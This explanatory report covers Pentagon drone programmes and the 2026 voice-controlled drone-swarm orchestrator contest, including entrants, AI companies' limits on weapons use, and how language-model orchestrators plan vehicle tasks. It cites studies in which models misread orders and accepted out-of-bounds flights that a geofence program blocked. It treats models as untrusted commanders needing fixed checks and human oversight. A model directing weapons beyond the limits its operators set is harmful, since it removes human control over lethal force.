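DIU did not disclose the value or timelines of the seven contracts, Breaking Defense noted. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the work was late. The best-documented case is L3Harris, whose entry for ACT was the AMORPHOUS program, according to Defense Daily's *L3Harris Details AMORPHOUS Autonomy Solution To Control ‘Thousands’ Of Unmanned Assets*. Munoz (2025), in *Navy League 2025*, reported that the phase of the company's work with DIU then under way ran until August 2025, when L3Harris planned to release a first usable version.

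An orchestrator depends on communication between a drone boat's own systems and outside autonomy software. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report reprinted in Dawn, describes two accidents that a source blamed on human error and software failures, including breakdowns in that communication. During a Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, a boat from a rival manufacturer hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain overboard.

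After the collision, DIU indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, whose software controlled some of the vessels. This may well have been the ACT contract, but Reuters did not name the contract, and L3Harris had several for AMORPHOUS. Reuters did not establish that L3Harris's software caused the accident, and the company said it stood behind the product's safety.

The other ACT work was apparently still in testing when Replicator's deadline passed. Kumar said in August 2025 that the Pentagon was putting the software through progressively harder tests and "blowing up some boats", which she considered a normal part of testing. A few weeks later, the Pentagon declined to give DefenseScoop any details of Replicator's status, cost or progress (*DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative — but questions linger*, 2025).

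#### Why separate software is harder to buy

A drone usually comes with its maker's software built in. Haley and colleagues describe how the Replicator team tried to buy software under separate contracts. More companies could then compete to write it, and an update could enable drones already in the field to work as a swarm.

One drawback is unclear responsibility. If one company's program steers another company's boat into a third company's boat, each has a reason to blame the others. Firms that build complete systems argue that one company should control both hardware and software because the result is more reliable. They would benefit from that arrangement, but the collision off California is some evidence for their point.

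Updates are also slower than the word suggests. According to Haley and colleagues, security rules and limited bandwidth rule out remote updates, so company technicians have to go to the drones. That is tolerable for 50 drones at one base. For thousands of drones on ships and islands across the Pacific, it could take longer than an enemy needs to find a new way of jamming them. (Observers in Ukraine report that new countermeasures can make a drone obsolete in as little as three months.)

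Another problem was who should maintain the software. The Army can maintain an Army drone, but no single service is the natural owner of a program that commands Army, Navy and Marine drones together. Kumar said Replicator had exposed this problem without solving it.

### From Replicator to DAWG

In November 2025 the Pentagon told The Washington Times that it had moved the entire Replicator portfolio from DIU to DAWG, a new group within US Special Operations Command. That was slightly overstated, because Hegseth had already given the resources for Replicator's second part, defending bases against enemy drones, to a separate task force in August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025).

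The Pentagon said the move would ensure "rapid procurement and fielding", while Responsible Statecraft attributes it to Replicator's problems. Both explanations can be true, since slow delivery was one of those problems. Two former officials told The Washington Times that the new structure could run into the same difficulties that Replicator had spent a year working through. Hicks and Sherman, however, argue that Replicator's purpose, methods and funding survived under other names. They have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the record on software supports it, since DAWG and DIU launched the AVO Challenge in January 2026 to obtain much the same thing as ACT.

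Maj. Gen. Steven Marks, DAWG's director by March 2026, told senators that the group's mission was to match what commanders needed with what engineers and factories could provide. Its engineers worked next to the troops who used the drones. In April a Pentagon official said that such testing included "orchestration tools for autonomy", according to Breaking Defense (2026).

The Pentagon also requested $54.6 billion for DAWG for the 2027 budget year, about 240 times the $225.9 million it had received for 2026. Only $1 billion of that was in the regular budget. The request covered many kinds of drones as well as software, so it doesn't show how much the Pentagon wanted to spend on coordination. (The Pentagon reorganized its drone offices again in July 2026.)

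### Drone Dominance

While DAWG took over Replicator, the Pentagon started the Drone Dominance programme, a much larger purchase of much smaller drones. The programme buys one-way attack drones, which carry explosives and destroy themselves on impact. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera.

In December 2025 the Pentagon set out a plan to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 drones in four rounds, called Gauntlets. In the first round, it planned to buy 30,000 drones from 12 companies at $5,000 each, or $150 million in total. The U.S. Army reported that over the next three rounds the order would rise to 150,000 drones, the price would fall to $2,300 each, and the number of companies would drop to five.

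The first Gauntlet took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in early 2026. Soldiers and other military operators flew and scored drones from 25 companies. Travis Metz, the programme's manager, described the rules in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026). The Pentagon posted quantities and prices in advance and promised to buy from whoever performed well. This was meant to remove the "valley of death", because a company could borrow money and build a factory knowing what orders a good score would bring. Metz said the winners would share orders for 30,000 drones and deliver them within five months.

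The second Gauntlet, at Fort Carson, Colorado, was harder than the first. Operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 drone models from 19 companies. All 11 models in the long-distance test reached 15 km, whereas only 24% of the drones in the first Gauntlet had reached 10 km. The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the nine companies that placed highest, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) reported that Neros, which competitive drone racers founded in 2023, received an order for 14,000 drones and Perennial Autonomy one for 8,000.

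The Pentagon says the second batch is cheaper than the first, but Terrill gives no unit prices. Neros had earned about $100 million in orders from the competitions, and its known orders total 18,400 drones, or roughly $5,400 each. That figure may include controllers and spare parts, but it is more than twice $2,300.

#### Missing parts

The companies had to deliver half of the first order within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, checked the programme's public tracker on 25 August, more than five months after the competition. It showed that the companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones ordered, or 60%. Only three of the 11 companies had finished. Drones from at least three companies were still waiting for inspection, so fewer were ready for use. The tracker's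 total is well below the 30,000 that Metz had announced.

Roblin thinks the likely cause is a shortage of motors, batteries, chips, sensors and other parts from outside China. Senator Roger Wicker said at the March hearing that Chinese companies hold more than 90% of the world market for small non-military drones. American law keeps Chinese components out of military drones, while Ukraine and Russia build millions of drones a year largely because they use Chinese parts. The Pentagon knew about the shortage beforehand and hoped that large orders would lead American suppliers to expand. A few months of late deliveries do not show that this plan has failed.

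The way the Pentagon buys these drones makes them harder to coordinate. Spreading orders over many companies protects the Pentagon if one company fails, but it also means the drones may use different controllers and software. The Pentagon wants AVO to work with any vehicle, so AVO would have to connect to each of these systems.

### How many pilots would they need?

The Congressional Research Service asked in September 2025 how many people the Pentagon would need to operate thousands of drones. The estimates here use the 60,000 drones planned after the second Gauntlet. They assume that every drone in the air needs its own pilot and that pilots work eight-hour shifts, so flying day and night takes three times as many pilots. The last column instead assumes software that lets one person handle five drones.

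| Share of the 60,000 in the air at once | Pilots at the controls | Pilots for flying day and night | Day and night, five drones per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 1,800 | 360 |
| 5% | 3,000 | 9,000 | 1,800 |
| 10% | 6,000 | 18,000 | 3,600 |

On these assumptions, flying a tenth of the drones would take about as many people as a large Army division, not counting those who repair drones, charge batteries or find targets. Software could free more than 14,000 of the people flying them, which makes the case for an orchestrator look very strong.

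The two right-hand columns apply only if the drones come back, but these are one-way drones. If a flight lasts half an hour, keeping 6,000 in the air uses up 12,000 an hour, and the whole order is gone in five hours. With 1% of the order in the air at a time, it lasts about two days.

It makes more sense to estimate how fast an army would use the drones. Suppose the 60,000 drones have to last 60 days of fighting, which allows 1,000 flights a day, and each flight takes an hour of a pilot's time, including preparation. Then 125 pilots working eight-hour shifts could fly them all. If the drone is in the air for half of that hour, only about 21 drones would be flying at any moment, on average.

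The real number would be higher than 125, because infantry units are spread out and each needs a pilot nearby. If 1,000 platoons each train two soldiers to fly drones, the Army needs 2,000 pilots however good its software is. An orchestrator would replace few of them, since a platoon that wants to hit one machine gun needs one drone and somebody to choose the target.

Hegseth's own description of small drones supports this objection. In his July 2025 memo he wrote that they "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes" (quoted in Klare, 2025, *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement*), and an army does not need one soldier for every munition it stocks. Better software on the drone itself may also help an infantry pilot more than an orchestrator would. Neros says its winning model can fly itself to a target the operator has selected, which helps when jamming cuts the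 video link just before impact.

The case for AVO depends more on how many drones a commander wants to use at once than on how many the Pentagon orders. If each drone needs its own pilot, an attack with 500 drones at once needs 500 pilots, even if it lasts ten minutes and happens once a month. The Pentagon's November statement about using consumable drones "in mass" suggests that it has such attacks in mind, although Ukrainian units mostly fly their drones one at a time.

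The case is stronger for the vehicles that DAWG buys. Wicker told the March hearing that DAWG would lead on larger one-way attack drones and small unmanned boats, while Drone Dominance concentrated on small FPV drones. Larger drones can fly for hours, so one operator may have dozens in the air from a series of launches. If boats have to arrive at the same time, a person or program must keep adjusting the plan as some fail or fall behind, which a pilot with a single video screen cannot do.

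## The January 2026 prize challenge and its entrants

The Pentagon had already used the ACT contracts of 2024 to try to obtain a program that could keep adjusting such a plan. It tried again with the AVO Challenge, a contest in which companies have to keep showing working software to stay in.

### The rules

Companies had 12 days to enter, from 13 to 25 January 2026. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) expected to divide up to $100 million in prize money among several winners but did not announce the size of each award.

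The contest is a series of sprints, each covering a harder part of the problem. DIU selected companies only once, before the first sprint, so none can join later. Only companies that complete a sprint can go on to the next.

Breaking Defense quoted guidance that required selected companies to be ready for Sprint 1 testing within 10 days of being notified. One selected company withdrew on 11 February, so the Pentagon had made its selection by then. A company starting from nothing on launch day would therefore have had less than six weeks to get something running. The timetable suited companies that already had a product. That makes sense if the aim is "market-ready" software, as DIU put it, but it also means that a company with a better idea in May could not enter.

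Emil Michael, then acting head of DIU, said the companies would work "shoulder‑to‑shoulder with operators" and prove their software in an operational environment. This would improve on DARPA's OFFSET experiments, where the two people who commanded Raytheon's swarm had spent years helping to develop it. Breaking Defense described the intended user as an ordinary servicemember without special training. The size of the improvement therefore depends on who the operators are, since someone who has spent six months beside a company's engineers is no longer an untrained user.

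### What the software has to do

The software has to accept orders by voice, text or touch. NextGen Defense reported that companies may offer only software, with no vehicles of their own. It also reported that the software has to run the military's existing vehicles with minimal modification, combine data from the whole fleet in real time, and stay within limits that the operator sets.

The condition about minimal modification makes it harder to support every maker's vehicles. If a boat reports its position in an unusual format, somebody has to change either the boat or the orchestrator. Under DIU's conditions, the orchestrator's maker has to do nearly all of this work and repeat it for every new vehicle model the Pentagon buys.

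The sample orders in the guidance vary in difficulty. One is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", which puts five vehicles in a diagonal line, each behind and to the left of the one in front. The operator has already chosen the vehicles and the formation, so the software only has to work out five positions and avoid collisions on the way. Another order, to hold position unless a threat crosses a named line, is harder because the software has to keep watching for a threat and react if one crosses the line.

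Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, DAWG's director at the time, wanted to go further, to orders that state only the commander's intent. An order might be "find out by noon whether anyone is using the old pier, and don't let them see you", and the software would have to decide whether to send a boat, an aircraft or both.

All of these count as voice control if the operator speaks them. A company could demonstrate five boats changing formation on a spoken command and still fall far short of what Donovan asked for. When the Pentagon publishes its results, the orders operators gave in the tests will matter at least as much as the number of vehicles.

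Breaking Defense wrote that voice control was probably the project's biggest challenge, because AI handled speech less well than text in January and battlefields are loud. Voice control is attractive because soldiers talk faster than they type, and in combat they want their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings. One company, Primordial, said it had already field-tested voice-operated drones for Army special operators.

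Coordinating a mixed fleet looks like a bigger obstacle than recognizing speech. Operators can type if the software can't make out their speech, but they have no such fallback if it can't coordinate the drones. Aditi Kumar, the former DIU deputy, said in 2025 that such coordination became much harder at around 30 drones.

#### Broken links

The companies also had to plan for jamming. According to NextGen Defense, the software must keep working without the cloud, meaning remote data centres. Under the guidance that Breaking Defense quoted, the orchestrator must work with intermittent connections but only "may also eventually need" to run without the cloud.

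The difference affects which AI a company can use. The most capable language models run in data centres. A computer small enough for a boat or a soldier's pack can run only a much smaller model, which is more likely to misread a complicated order. An entry that does well in a test with a good connection may do worse without one.

The guidance also requires a realistic display of which vehicles the operator can reach and what they are doing by themselves. Suppose a robot boat loses contact at 10:00, and at 10:03 the operator orders it to stop. A realistic display would show that the boat's last known position is three minutes old, that the order has not arrived, and what the boat will do in the meantime. If the display showed only the last known position and marked the order as sent, the operator would think the boat had stopped while it was still moving.

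One of the OFFSET commanders had this problem with outdated positions. The requirement gets harder to meet as the fleet grows, because a screen that flags every outdated position and undelivered order for 50 vehicles may overwhelm the operator with warnings.

Neither Breaking Defense nor NextGen Defense reported a minimum number of vehicles, a time limit for carrying out an order or an acceptable rate of errors. Outsiders would need to know any such thresholds the organisers set for each sprint to judge what passing it means.

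### From software to targets

DIU did not describe the individual sprints when it launched the challenge. The best public account comes from Bloomberg, which reported that there would be five phases (presumably the sprints). The first phase is for software development only, and real vehicles come later. The Pentagon also wants later phases to cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and ultimately "launch to termination".

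The later phases include sharing information about targets, which goes well beyond arranging vehicles in formation. For example, a scout drone might spot a missile launcher, and the software would pass the location to an armed boat. A human could still have to approve the attack after the boat has the location, so the software would not necessarily decide what to attack.

"Launch to termination" is more ambiguous. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* took the later phases to include attacking the target. That is a natural reading for a one-way attack drone, which is supposed to explode at the end of its flight. But "termination" can also mean the end of any flight, in which case the phrase would only mean that the software handles the whole mission.

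The Decoder's reading is probably right, at least for some of the drones. Michael Dodd, DIU's acting deputy director, said at the launch that the software would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of the Pentagon's vehicles, and Bloomberg took this to mean that the drones would have offensive uses. The Pentagon also wants to use the software with large numbers of cheap drones, and most of the cheap drones it is buying are flying bombs. Newsroom America's summary of the November statement doesn't mention targets or weapons, so it doesn't show whether any company reached those phases.

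### Why the challenge was still running in November

If the first sprint began by 21 February, ten days after the latest possible date for the selection, the planned six months ended around 21 August. By 19 November, the challenge had therefore taken about nine months, three more than planned.

Newsroom America's summary gives no explanation, but it describes the evaluation in the past tense. That could mean the testing was over by November and officials were still choosing winners or negotiating contracts, or that only some of the sprints were over. A single verb in a summary of a press release is weak evidence for either.

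The schedule was very tight from the start, with five phases in six months. Companies have about five weeks per phase to build the next part of the software, try it with operators and have it assessed. That is feasible without real vehicles, but tests with them require a range, safety crews and tolerable weather. Rain and wind disrupted the last OFFSET experiment, and DIU paused a software contract after the boat collision off California.

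The Pentagon's reorganization may also have caused delays. The department announced its new drone office on 1 July, when the later phases should have been under way. The dates are the only evidence for this explanation.

The delay may also have happened because most companies failed a sprint, and the organisers repeated it or made it easier rather than end the contest with nobody left. Bloomberg's sources said that progress through the phases would depend on the participants' success and interest, and the public record can't rule this explanation out. An unrealistic schedule still seems the most likely cause, partly because Replicator and its software also ran late. If that was the cause, a three-month delay is poor evidence that the software doesn't work.

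### Who is taking part

Almost everything the public knows about the entrants comes from Bloomberg, which relied mostly on unnamed people, though it also saw one of the winning proposals and internal records about Google. DIU did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. Reuters repeated Bloomberg's story about SpaceX but could not verify it independently, and most other outlets only repeated what Bloomberg had found.

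| Company | Reported part in the challenge | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX and xAI | Selected; expected to work on the entire project together | Unnamed people |
| Applied Intuition | Selected; leads a bid with OpenAI as a partner | Unnamed people and the proposal, which Bloomberg saw |
| OpenAI | Supplies AI to two selected bids, to translate orders | Unnamed people and the proposal; OpenAI confirmed that two bids included its technology |
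| Palantir | Selected; role unknown | Bloomberg, without a stated source |
| Google | Selected; withdrew on 11 February | Unnamed people and records that Bloomberg saw |
| Anthropic | Applied; not selected | Unnamed people |

The list is incomplete because Bloomberg, which wrote in February that the Pentagon had selected "only a handful" of companies, did not name them all. The list also covers only the start of the contest. Any of these companies may have failed a sprint since then, and Newsroom America's summary of the November statement names none of them. NextGen Defense has described Scout AI's Fury Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which also turns spoken orders into tasks for ground vehicles and drones, but the similar name does not show that Scout AI entered the contest.

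#### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI reportedly have the widest role of the AI companies in the contest. SpaceX had long been a military contractor for rockets and satellites, but not for software that directs weapons. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, already had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was recruiting engineers with security clearances.

Elon Musk, who controls both companies, signed an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015 and has argued for a ban on offensive weapons that choose and attack their own targets beyond meaningful human control. An orchestrator isn't necessarily such a weapon, so Musk may see no contradiction. Neither company answered Bloomberg's questions, and Musk did not mention weapons software when he announced their merger in early February.

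#### OpenAI and its partners

In April Bloomberg listed OpenAI among the companies that the Pentagon had picked. Its earlier reports more precisely described OpenAI as a supplier to two other companies' bids, one of them led by Applied Intuition. Applied Intuition has some experience with such software. Janes described a British demonstration in which operators in a shipping container used the company's program to direct drones from two manufacturers.

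In the proposal that Bloomberg saw, OpenAI's part is "mission control", which converts a commander's instructions, spoken or otherwise, into digital ones. Two people told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targets. An OpenAI spokesperson said that both bids included the company's open-source technology and that OpenAI would make sure any use complied with its policies.

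#### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also applied, but the Pentagon did not select it, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Anthropic was already arguing with the Pentagon when it applied, because the company was demanding guarantees that the military would not use its AI for domestic surveillance, or to control autonomous weapons without adequate human oversight.

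Bloomberg could not find out why the Pentagon turned Anthropic down, so this dispute may or may not have been the reason. The formal break came at least two weeks after the selection for AVO. On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the Pentagon's terms, saying "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request", as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Rejects Latest Pentagon Offer, Escalating AI Feud* (2026). The next day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

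Anthropic submitted its proposal during this dispute because it thought the work stayed within its limits, even though the result could be a lethal swarm. A person familiar with the proposal explained the reasoning in NDTV's syndicated version of the story, *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*. Claude would translate the commander's intent and coordinate the fleet, but it would not choose targets or make decisions about weapons. A human could monitor the system and stop it if necessary. Anthropic also proposed joint research with the Pentagon on how to develop and evaluate autonomous weapons safely.

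On this account, Anthropic offered to do more than OpenAI, because its AI would have coordinated the drones as well as translated the orders. The account comes from one unnamed person, who may have wanted to make the company look good. The human could stop the drones only while the radio link worked.

#### Google's withdrawal

Google got further than Anthropic. The Pentagon selected Google's proposal, but on 11 February the company told the government that it would not continue, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Records Bloomberg saw show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing".

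Google's public explanation was yet another one. UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which reprints the Bloomberg story, quotes a spokesperson as saying that Google had "decided not to pursue a bid". That is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon having already selected its bid. The spokesperson did not address the ethics review. Several employees who had worked on the bid were disappointed by the withdrawal. Google therefore apparently had people who wanted to do the work, which makes the ethics review the more convincing reason.

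Google kept working with the Pentagon after leaving the drone contest. In late April it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI in classified work for "any lawful government purpose", a day after more than 580 employees had urged it to refuse. Google had left the contest about 11 weeks before signing the deal, but Bloomberg only revealed this on the day of the signing. The headline of The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* wrongly puts both events on the same day.

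### The companies' limits on weapons use

The positions below are the latest that the companies or their executives reportedly stated between February and April 2026. Some may have changed since.

| Company | Stated limit | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its agreement for classified work requires "human responsibility for the use of force" | Late February |
| Anthropic | No "fully autonomous weapons" | Early March |
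| Google | No autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight" | Late April |
| SpaceX and xAI | None reported for the challenge | February |

Bloomberg reported no limits for Palantir or Applied Intuition.

None of the stated limits requires a human to approve each attack. A commander who sends out a swarm can be responsible for what it hits without having approved any particular target. People can disagree about what counts as "appropriate" oversight, and a weapon that a human can stop is arguably not "fully" autonomous. All three limits would therefore allow an AI company to help build an orchestrator for armed drones, as long as a human supervised it.

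#### Is translation a safe place to stop?

OpenAI's reported role in the challenge is narrower than its general limit allows. Some defence officials wanted the same restriction for all generative AI, which produces text and other content. They told Bloomberg it should only translate orders, not control how the drones behave. Several people also worried about what would happen if it turned speech into operational decisions with no human in the loop.

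The restriction lets an operator read a translated order and correct it before any drone moves, whereas nobody can check every adjustment an AI makes while steering a swarm.

Even a language model that only translates orders can cause the drones to do the wrong thing, because language models sometimes produce false output and present it as reliable. Suppose the commander tells the drones to wait unless a threat crosses Line Bravo, and the model leaves out the condition or writes down a different line. The drones would then follow the wrong order. The more an order leaves to the software, the more interpretation the translation requires. "Echelon left" requires almost none, but translating the kind of order that Donovan wants already involves some of the planning. The restriction therefore works best for simple orders, or when the operator has time to check the translation.

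#### Keeping the AI in the cloud

Another proposal, raised during Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon, was to keep the company's models in the cloud and out of the weapons themselves. The models would have analysed intelligence before an operation but not made decisions to kill. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, citing a report in The Atlantic, wrote that Anthropic quickly rejected this and that OpenAI accepted a very similar arrangement hours later. Anthropic reasoned that the boundary between the cloud and the battlefield was "less a wall and more of a gradient".

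An orchestrator is a good example of what Anthropic meant. A model in a data centre in Virginia could translate an order, divide it among 20 drones and send each drone its instructions without running on a weapon. Its influence on the attack would be about the same as if it ran on a laptop at the front. The main difference is that a model in the cloud could no longer send the drones anything if the enemy jammed the link.

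#### Who would check?

A limit also needs someone to enforce it. In February, according to The Decoder, the Pentagon held that it could use commercial AI regardless of the maker's guidelines as long as it obeyed American law. Google's contract is close to that position. The Next Web described the contract's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons as advisory, and the government can ask for changes to the safety settings. UAS Vision's reprint, citing The Information, adds that Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions.

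Even a binding limit is hard to check in classified work. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) raised the question of how a company would know whether the Pentagon was complying. One answer was that "the whole game" was building safe infrastructure and then having oversight of how the military used it.

OpenAI may be the least able to oversee how its technology is used, although it accepted the narrowest role. If its open-source technology is a model that partners can download, they can run it on their own computers, where OpenAI cannot see the orders the model translates or switch it off. Such a model suits a battlefield without a reliable connection. But keeping the promise that every use will stay within company policy would depend mostly on what the partners and the Pentagon chose to tell OpenAI.

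## How an orchestrator turns an order into vehicle commands

AVO's design is not public, and each competing company may have its own. But researchers have published many systems that do the same kind of job, and most work through similar steps. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) describes a typical sequence for aircraft: a language model interprets the instruction, then other programs choose the places to visit, plot a path between them, fly the aircraft along it and monitor the flight. An orchestrator also has to divide the work among several vehicles.

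Suppose an operator has two small unmanned aircraft, A and B, and an unmanned boat, C, all unarmed. She says: "Search the coast from the lighthouse to the river mouth for a missing fishing boat. Stay out of the bird reserve and finish by noon."

Research on such teams is new. *LLM-VLM Fusion Framework for Autonomous Maritime Port Inspection* (2026), which describes an aircraft and a boat that inspect a port together, reports that earlier language-model planners for vehicles at sea did not plan for mixed teams.

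### From speech to a structured task

The first program turns the operator's voice into text. Speech recognition software picks the most probable words, so in a strong wind it may write a wrong word rather than leave a gap. Short words can matter most, since losing "out" from "stay out of the bird reserve" could reverse the order. Strachan's *Team Players* describes work at the US Naval Research Laboratory on differences in accent and dialect, and on combining speech with gestures and touch. A simpler safeguard is to show the operator the text, or read it back to her, before any vehicle moves.

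The next program converts the text into a structured task, which is a form with fixed fields that other software can read.

| Field | What the operator said | What the software still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find a missing fishing boat | What the boat looks like, and what to do on finding it |
| Area | From the lighthouse to the river mouth | Map coordinates, and how far out to sea to look |
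| Limits | Stay out of the bird reserve | The reserve's boundary and a safety margin |
| Deadline | Finish by noon | The time zone, and whether the vehicles must be home by then |

For this step, many recent systems use a large language model, the kind of AI that runs chatbots. People can phrase the same order in hundreds of ways, and a language model can handle wordings its makers never listed. It can also look up some details missing from the order. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) had models fly a simulated drone to the nearest hospital and back. The models had to find the hospital through a map service, and they completed 37 of 51 flights.

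A map doesn't show how far out to sea the operator wants to look. Strachan warns that language models tend to fill such gaps with assumptions; vague orders leave the most gaps. *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (2026) describes a system that combines language models with a conventional planner. In tests on tasks for robot teams, the system succeeded in 95% of compound tasks and 84% of complex ones, but only 60% of vague ones.

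One remedy is to make orders more uniform. *Compositional Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that puts each order into a standard template, written by experts, before planning starts. The method's success rate was 100% on basic missions, 93% on basic missions that needed more advanced code, and 87% on advanced missions. But operators would need training if they had to learn a template, and the Pentagon wants people to be able to command AVO without training.

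*Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for an aircraft and ground robots whose planner can also request clarification of an order. In one test, the order was to inspect a black vehicle at the end of a driveway, but the vehicle was at the beginning. The robot found the right vehicle in both attempts without asking for clarification.

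The software's questions take up the operator's time, and the operator can't answer them if an enemy is jamming the radio. Breaking Defense wrote that AVO should adapt its plan without "freezing up" and asking for new instructions. The best time for questions is therefore before launch. Suppose that in the coast search, the software asks how far out to look and what "finish" means. The operator answers that one kilometre is enough and that only the searching has to end by noon.

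### Checks before anything moves

Conventional software then applies fixed rules to the structured task. It checks whether each aircraft has enough battery to reach the area, search it and return, and whether the water is deep enough for the boat. If the language model's draft sends aircraft B straight across the bird reserve, the software compares the route with the reserve's boundary, rejects the route and reports the reason, so that the model or a route planner can produce another.

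It makes sense to let a simple program overrule a much more capable language model, because the simple program gives the same answer every time and engineers can test it thoroughly. A language model may misapply a rule that one line of ordinary code would apply correctly.

Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, put six language models in charge of ten simulated drones. In one mission, the drones collected readings from sensors on the ground, and the model then had to turn on irrigation if the average humidity was too low or the average temperature too high. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each collected all the readings in 90% of their runs but made the right decision in only 40%. GPT-5.2 tended to irrigate when it should not have, while DeepSeek tended not to irrigate when it should have.

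Language models are also bad at keeping time. Ramos Silva and Burke asked for a hover of about ten seconds in 110 simulated flights, and only 26 came within two seconds of that. A model has no clock, so it can wait only by making another request to the drone's software, and each exchange typically took between 0.6 and 3.1 seconds, depending on the model. Ordinary code should therefore keep track of the noon deadline. The delay also makes such a model too slow to use for avoiding collisions.

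Fixed limits worked much better. Ramos Silva and Burke treated every model as an "untrusted commander" and put a program between it and the drone to enforce a geofence, a boundary the aircraft may not cross. In 110 trials, they ordered a flight to a point 50 km away, far outside the fence. The models declined in 48 trials, and the program blocked the command in the other 62. With similar software that had no geofence, the drone left its permitted area in 9 of 30 trials.

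#### Valid plans that are wrong

These checks stop forbidden or impossible plans, but they may pass a plan that is merely wrong. Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, traced orders through a system with 20 simulated robots. An operator asked for a column, with the robots one behind another, but the language model wrote a plan for a line, with the robots side by side. The software accepted the plan because its format was correct, and the robots moved into the wrong formation. AVO's "echelon left" order also names a formation, so it could be turned into the wrong plan too, even though it leaves little to interpret.

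In three other plans, the model sent an extra robot to pick up a load it had already assigned to another robot. These plans were also valid. The researchers added a rule to detect duplicates, which works for that mistake but not for ones nobody has foreseen.

In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), the best model turned 91.4% of orders into plans that the machines could carry out, and 87.9% into plans that also did what the order asked. About one in 26 of the workable plans therefore didn't follow the order. Many such plans would pass safety rules, but an operator may notice the mistake if the software draws the plan on a map before the vehicles leave.

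### Dividing the work

In the coast search, the planner splits the coast into three sectors and estimates how many minutes each vehicle needs to reach each sector. The times here are illustrative.

| Vehicle | Sector 1 | Sector 2 | Sector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Aircraft B | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Boat C | 20 | 16 | 11 |

Each vehicle gets one sector. An obvious method is to assign the shortest trip first, which sends aircraft A to sector 1 in 4 minutes. The shortest remaining trip is aircraft B's 9 minutes to sector 2, which leaves the boat with an 11-minute trip to sector 3. The total travel time is 24 minutes.

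A better plan sends aircraft A to sector 2, B to sector 1 and the boat to sector 3, for a total of 5 + 5 + 11 = 21 minutes. Aircraft A travels a minute longer, but this frees sector 1 for B, which saves four minutes.

Three vehicles can be assigned to three sectors in six ways, and a program can try them all. Ten vehicles and ten sectors allow more than 3.6 million assignments, and 20 of each allow about 2.4 billion billion. In 1955 the mathematician Harold Kuhn published a method that finds the best assignment without trying every one, and an ordinary computer can run it for dozens of vehicles in a fraction of a second.

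The better plan saves three minutes of travel, and therefore fuel, but the search takes just as long to set up because the boat arrives last in both plans, after 11 minutes. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) also distinguishes plans that reduce total travel from plans that finish the last task sooner. The assignment that uses the least fuel may not be the fastest, so the structured task should state whether the operator's priority is fuel or speed.

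A language model is the wrong tool for this calculation. Tuzov and colleagues cite earlier tests in which models failed to plan routes for several robots through rooms and mazes, and their own system uses a dedicated planner instead. In *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025), a model that directed robots step by step gave sensible orders for finding objects, but it failed every attempt at a task that required the robots to carry the objects together, because it could not keep them synchronised.

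#### One planner or an auction

In central planning, one computer collects every vehicle's position and assigns the work. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) says this can produce the best overall plan, but it has a single point of failure, works poorly with large teams and is sensitive to communication delays.

Alternatively, the vehicles can hold an auction. Each one broadcasts a bid for the sector it can reach soonest, and the shortest travel time wins. Aircraft A bids four minutes for sector 1 and aircraft B bids five, while the boat bids 11 minutes for sector 3. A wins sector 1, and B gets sector 2. This produces the 24-minute plan because the auction does not account for the time B would save if A gave up sector 1.

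Practical versions are more elaborate. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) describes a common one in which each robot lists the tasks that suit it best, compares bids with the others, and moves on to its next task if another robot outbids it. The robots repeat the comparison whenever their lists change, and also at regular intervals in case they have missed something.

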